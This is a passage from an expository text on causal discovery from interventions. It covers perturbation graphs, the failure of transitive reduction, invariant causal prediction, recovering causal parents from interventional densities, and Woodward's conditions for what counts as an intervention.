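| Linear, with two paths that don't cancel | X → M, M → Y, X → Y | X → M, M → Y, X → Y |
| Linear, with two paths that cancel | X → M, M → Y, X → Y | X → M, M → Y |
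| Lamp, brightness and sensor | X → M, M → Y | X → M, M → Y |

The perturbation graph can't distinguish the linear chain from the model with an additional direct arrow, or two cancelling paths from an insensitive chain. Knowing that the equations are linear would help with the second pair. A linear chain transmits an effect whenever both of its links do, so if X affects M and M affects Y but X doesn't affect Y, there must be another path.

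The choice of baseline also matters. In the coin example, comparing do(X:=0) with do(X:=1) would not reveal the arrow from X to Y, but comparing either with the undisturbed system would. Neither baseline would reveal the arrow from H to Y, because setting H to any value leaves Y at 0.

Researchers often look for correlations in pooled observational and experimental data. As Waldorp and colleagues explain, such a correlation is not enough to establish a directed path. Suppose a common cause gives X and Y a correlation of 0.5 when nobody intervenes. Randomising X reduces this to 0. If X keeps the same mean and variance, pooling equal amounts of the two kinds of data gives a correlation of 0.25, even though X has no effect on Y. Researchers also have to check that intervening on X changes the distribution of Y.

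### Removing indirect arrows

Biologists try to remove the indirect arrows from a perturbation graph with a procedure called transitive reduction. One common rule deletes the arrow from X to Y if some other path connects them and every correlation along that path is larger in absolute value than the correlation between X and Y. The reasoning is that a direct connection ought to produce a relatively strong correlation.

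Waldorp and colleagues show how this rule can fail. Suppose X influences Y only along two paths, each through one intermediate variable, and all four links have a standardised coefficient of −0.2. Each path contributes (−0.2) × (−0.2) = 0.04, so the correlation between X and Y is 0.08. This is weaker than the correlations along the paths, so the rule correctly deletes the arrow from X to Y. Now add a true direct arrow with a coefficient of −0.1. The correlation becomes 0.08 − 0.1 = −0.02, which is still weaker than those along the paths, so the rule wrongly deletes the true arrow.

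Partial cancellation makes this example worse, but the rule can fail without it. If the direct coefficient were +0.1, the correlation would be 0.18. This is still smaller than the correlations along the other paths, so the rule would delete the arrow.

The rule can also keep an arrow that doesn't exist. If there is no direct arrow and all four links have a coefficient of 0.6, the paths together give a correlation of 0.72. The rule keeps the false arrow because 0.72 is larger than the 0.6 correlation between X and each intermediate variable.

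Waldorp and colleagues recommend a method called invariant causal prediction instead. Its main idea is that the distribution of Y given all of its parents should stay the same when somebody intervenes elsewhere in the system. To find Y's parents, a researcher does the following:

1. Collect data without intervention and from interventions on variables other than Y.
2. For every set of possible predictors, check whether the distribution of Y given those predictors is the same in all the datasets.
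3. Keep only the variables that belong to every set that passes.

In a chain X → M → Y, for example, every set that passes includes M once the interventions are varied enough, but some of these sets omit X. Under the method's assumptions, the researcher can choose an upper limit on the probability of including any false parent.

The method needs suitable interventions to find a cancelled arrow. In the earlier model, M := 2X + $N_M$ and Y := 3M − 6X + $N_Y$, where X and the noise terms have variance 1. If researchers intervene only on X, the distribution of Y never changes, so even the empty set of predictors passes. Because the method returns only variables that belong to every passing set, it returns no parents. It therefore names no false parents, but it also fails to identify X and M.

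Intervening on M as well solves the problem. Setting M to 1 changes the variance of Y from 10 to 37, so the empty set fails. Using X alone or M alone as a predictor also fails. Only the pair passes, so the method correctly identifies both X and M as parents of Y. With many variables, though, checking every set takes a lot of work, because each additional candidate doubles the number of sets.

### Recovering the parents from full distributions

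Perturbation graphs use only the distribution of one outcome at a time. Recording all the other variables jointly after each intervention gives much more information. By the earlier argument about single-variable experiments, these joint distributions are enough to recover the whole graph if causal minimality holds, every combination of values has positive density, and the model includes all common causes.

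Let r stand for the values of all the variables except X. Dividing the undisturbed density by the density of the other variables after setting X leaves only X's own factor:

$$\frac{p(x, r)}{p(r \mid do(X:=x))} = p(x \mid pa_X).$$

X's parents are exactly the other variables on which this ratio depends.

The cancelling model shows how this works. Write φ for the density of a normal variable with mean 0 and variance 1. The undisturbed density is

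$$\varphi(x)\,\varphi(m - 2x)\,\varphi(y - 3m + 6x).$$

| Variable set | Density of the other two variables | Ratio | Parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | φ(m − 2x) φ(y − 3m + 6x) | φ(x) | None |
| M | φ(x) φ(y − 3m + 6x) | φ(m − 2x) | X |
| Y | φ(x) φ(m − 2x) | φ(y − 3m + 6x) | X and M |

The last row uses an intervention on Y to recover the arrow from X to Y that the perturbation graph missed. Setting Y changes neither X nor M, so their dependence on Y in the undisturbed data must come from arrows into Y.

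The collider model, X → M ← Y, has the same undisturbed density as the cancelling model but gives a different ratio for Y. When m and y are both 0, changing x from 0 to 1 reduces the ratio in the cancelling model from about 0.4 to 6 × 10⁻⁹. In the collider model, Y has no parents, so the ratio is about 0.126 at both values of x.

Researchers often can't set the outcome, and it would be unethical to give women thrombosis to study its causes. But they can skip the experiment on any one variable. The experiments on X and M give the factors φ(x) and φ(m − 2x), and dividing the undisturbed density by both leaves the factor for Y.

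Leaving out a common cause is more serious. Suppose the researchers in the treatment example don't record severity. When the doctors choose, 30% of all patients receive treatment and recover, while 20% receive it and don't. Treating everyone gives a recovery rate of 45%. The ratio for treatment is therefore 0.30/0.45 ≈ 0.67 for patients who recover and 0.20/0.55 ≈ 0.36 for those who don't. This ratio depends on recovery, so recovery looks like a cause of treatment.

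If these ratios were conditional probabilities, the ratios for treatment and no treatment would add up to 1. They add up to about 1.27 for patients who recover and 0.78 for the others. Each sum is the outcome's undisturbed probability divided by its probability under either rule (0.57/0.45 and 0.43/0.55). The disagreement between the two baselines is therefore a sign that a common cause is missing. Once the researchers record severity, the ratio for treatment is 0.8 in severe cases and 0.2 in mild ones, whether or not the patient recovers.

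All of this assumes the researchers know the densities exactly. Ten two-valued variables have 1,024 combinations of values, and estimating the probability of each one after each intervention would take a lot of data.

### Starting from interventional distributions

With this ratio, one could start with the interventional distributions and use them to define the arrows. The usual order is to start with a graph or equations and derive what interventions do.

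Causal spaces already start from interventional distributions, but their two axioms are too weak to guarantee a graph. They require only that intervening on no variables leaves the distribution unchanged, and that a variable takes the value an intervention sets it to.

For example, suppose X and Y are fair coin tosses that match 90% of the time, and that setting either one has the same result as observing it, so the other still matches with probability 0.9. This satisfies both axioms. Yet the ratio for X is 0.45/0.9 = 0.5 when the two match and 0.05/0.1 = 0.5 when they don't, so X appears to have no parents. The same is true of Y, so the graph has no arrows even though setting either variable affects the other.

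Three requirements for interventions on single variables rule out such cases. Each ratio must be a conditional probability, the arrows must not form a loop, and the product of the ratios must equal the undisturbed density. The last requirement fails here because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, while the probability that X and Y both equal 1 is 0.45. When all three hold, the arrows form a graph that satisfies the Markov condition, and the truncated factorisation gives the correct result for each single intervention. Interventions on several variables at once need a separate, similar requirement.

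A theory of this kind needs a criterion for which actions in the world count as setting X, but it doesn't need the assumption that a true graph exists before anyone intervenes.

### What counts as setting X

Pearl requires an intervention on X to leave every other equation unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this requirement makes it circular to define "X causes Y" in terms of interventions, because to know that an action was an intervention, one would already have to know that it left any mechanism connecting X to Y intact.

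The circularity could protect a false model from refutation. Suppose someone believes the collider graph X → M ← Y, and an experimenter uses a drug to change M. The distribution of Y changes, although the graph implies it should not. The believer could reply that the drug must also have altered Y's equation, so it wasn't an intervention on M alone. If the only test of an intervention is whether the other equations in the favoured model still hold, no experiment can count against that model.

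Woodward tries to avoid this by describing the intervention without mentioning the relationship between X and Y. An intervention on X with respect to Y must meet four conditions:

- It completely determines X, so X's usual causes no longer affect it.
- It doesn't affect Y by a route that avoids X.
- It has no cause that affects Y by a route that avoids X.
- It leaves the other causes of Y unchanged, except those on the path from X to Y.

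Giving patients a pill can violate the second condition if being treated makes them feel better whatever the pill contains. An experimenter who uses the air pressure to decide where to set a barometer's needle violates the third, so the needle will still predict storms even though moving it doesn't cause them.

These conditions are still causal, so they can't reduce causation to anything non-causal. But we can often check them without knowing whether X affects Y. In the dispute over the collider graph, the experimenter could test whether the drug affects Y when something else holds M fixed. If the drug has no effect then, the believer's reply fails.

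Sometimes no physical process meets the conditions. For example, anything massive enough to move the Moon might also pull directly on the tides. Woodward considers it enough that Newton's theory predicts what would happen if only the Moon's pull were different.

Psychologists face a more practical version of the problem, because an intervention may affect more than the variable it targets. Waldorp and colleagues describe a design in which researchers measure people's attitudes to eating meat before and after presenting a scenario about the meat industry's carbon emissions. The scenario targets the belief that meat production harms the environment, but it might also directly make people feel guilty. Guilt would then rise even if the belief had no effect on it, and the researchers could mistakenly draw an arrow from the belief to guilt.
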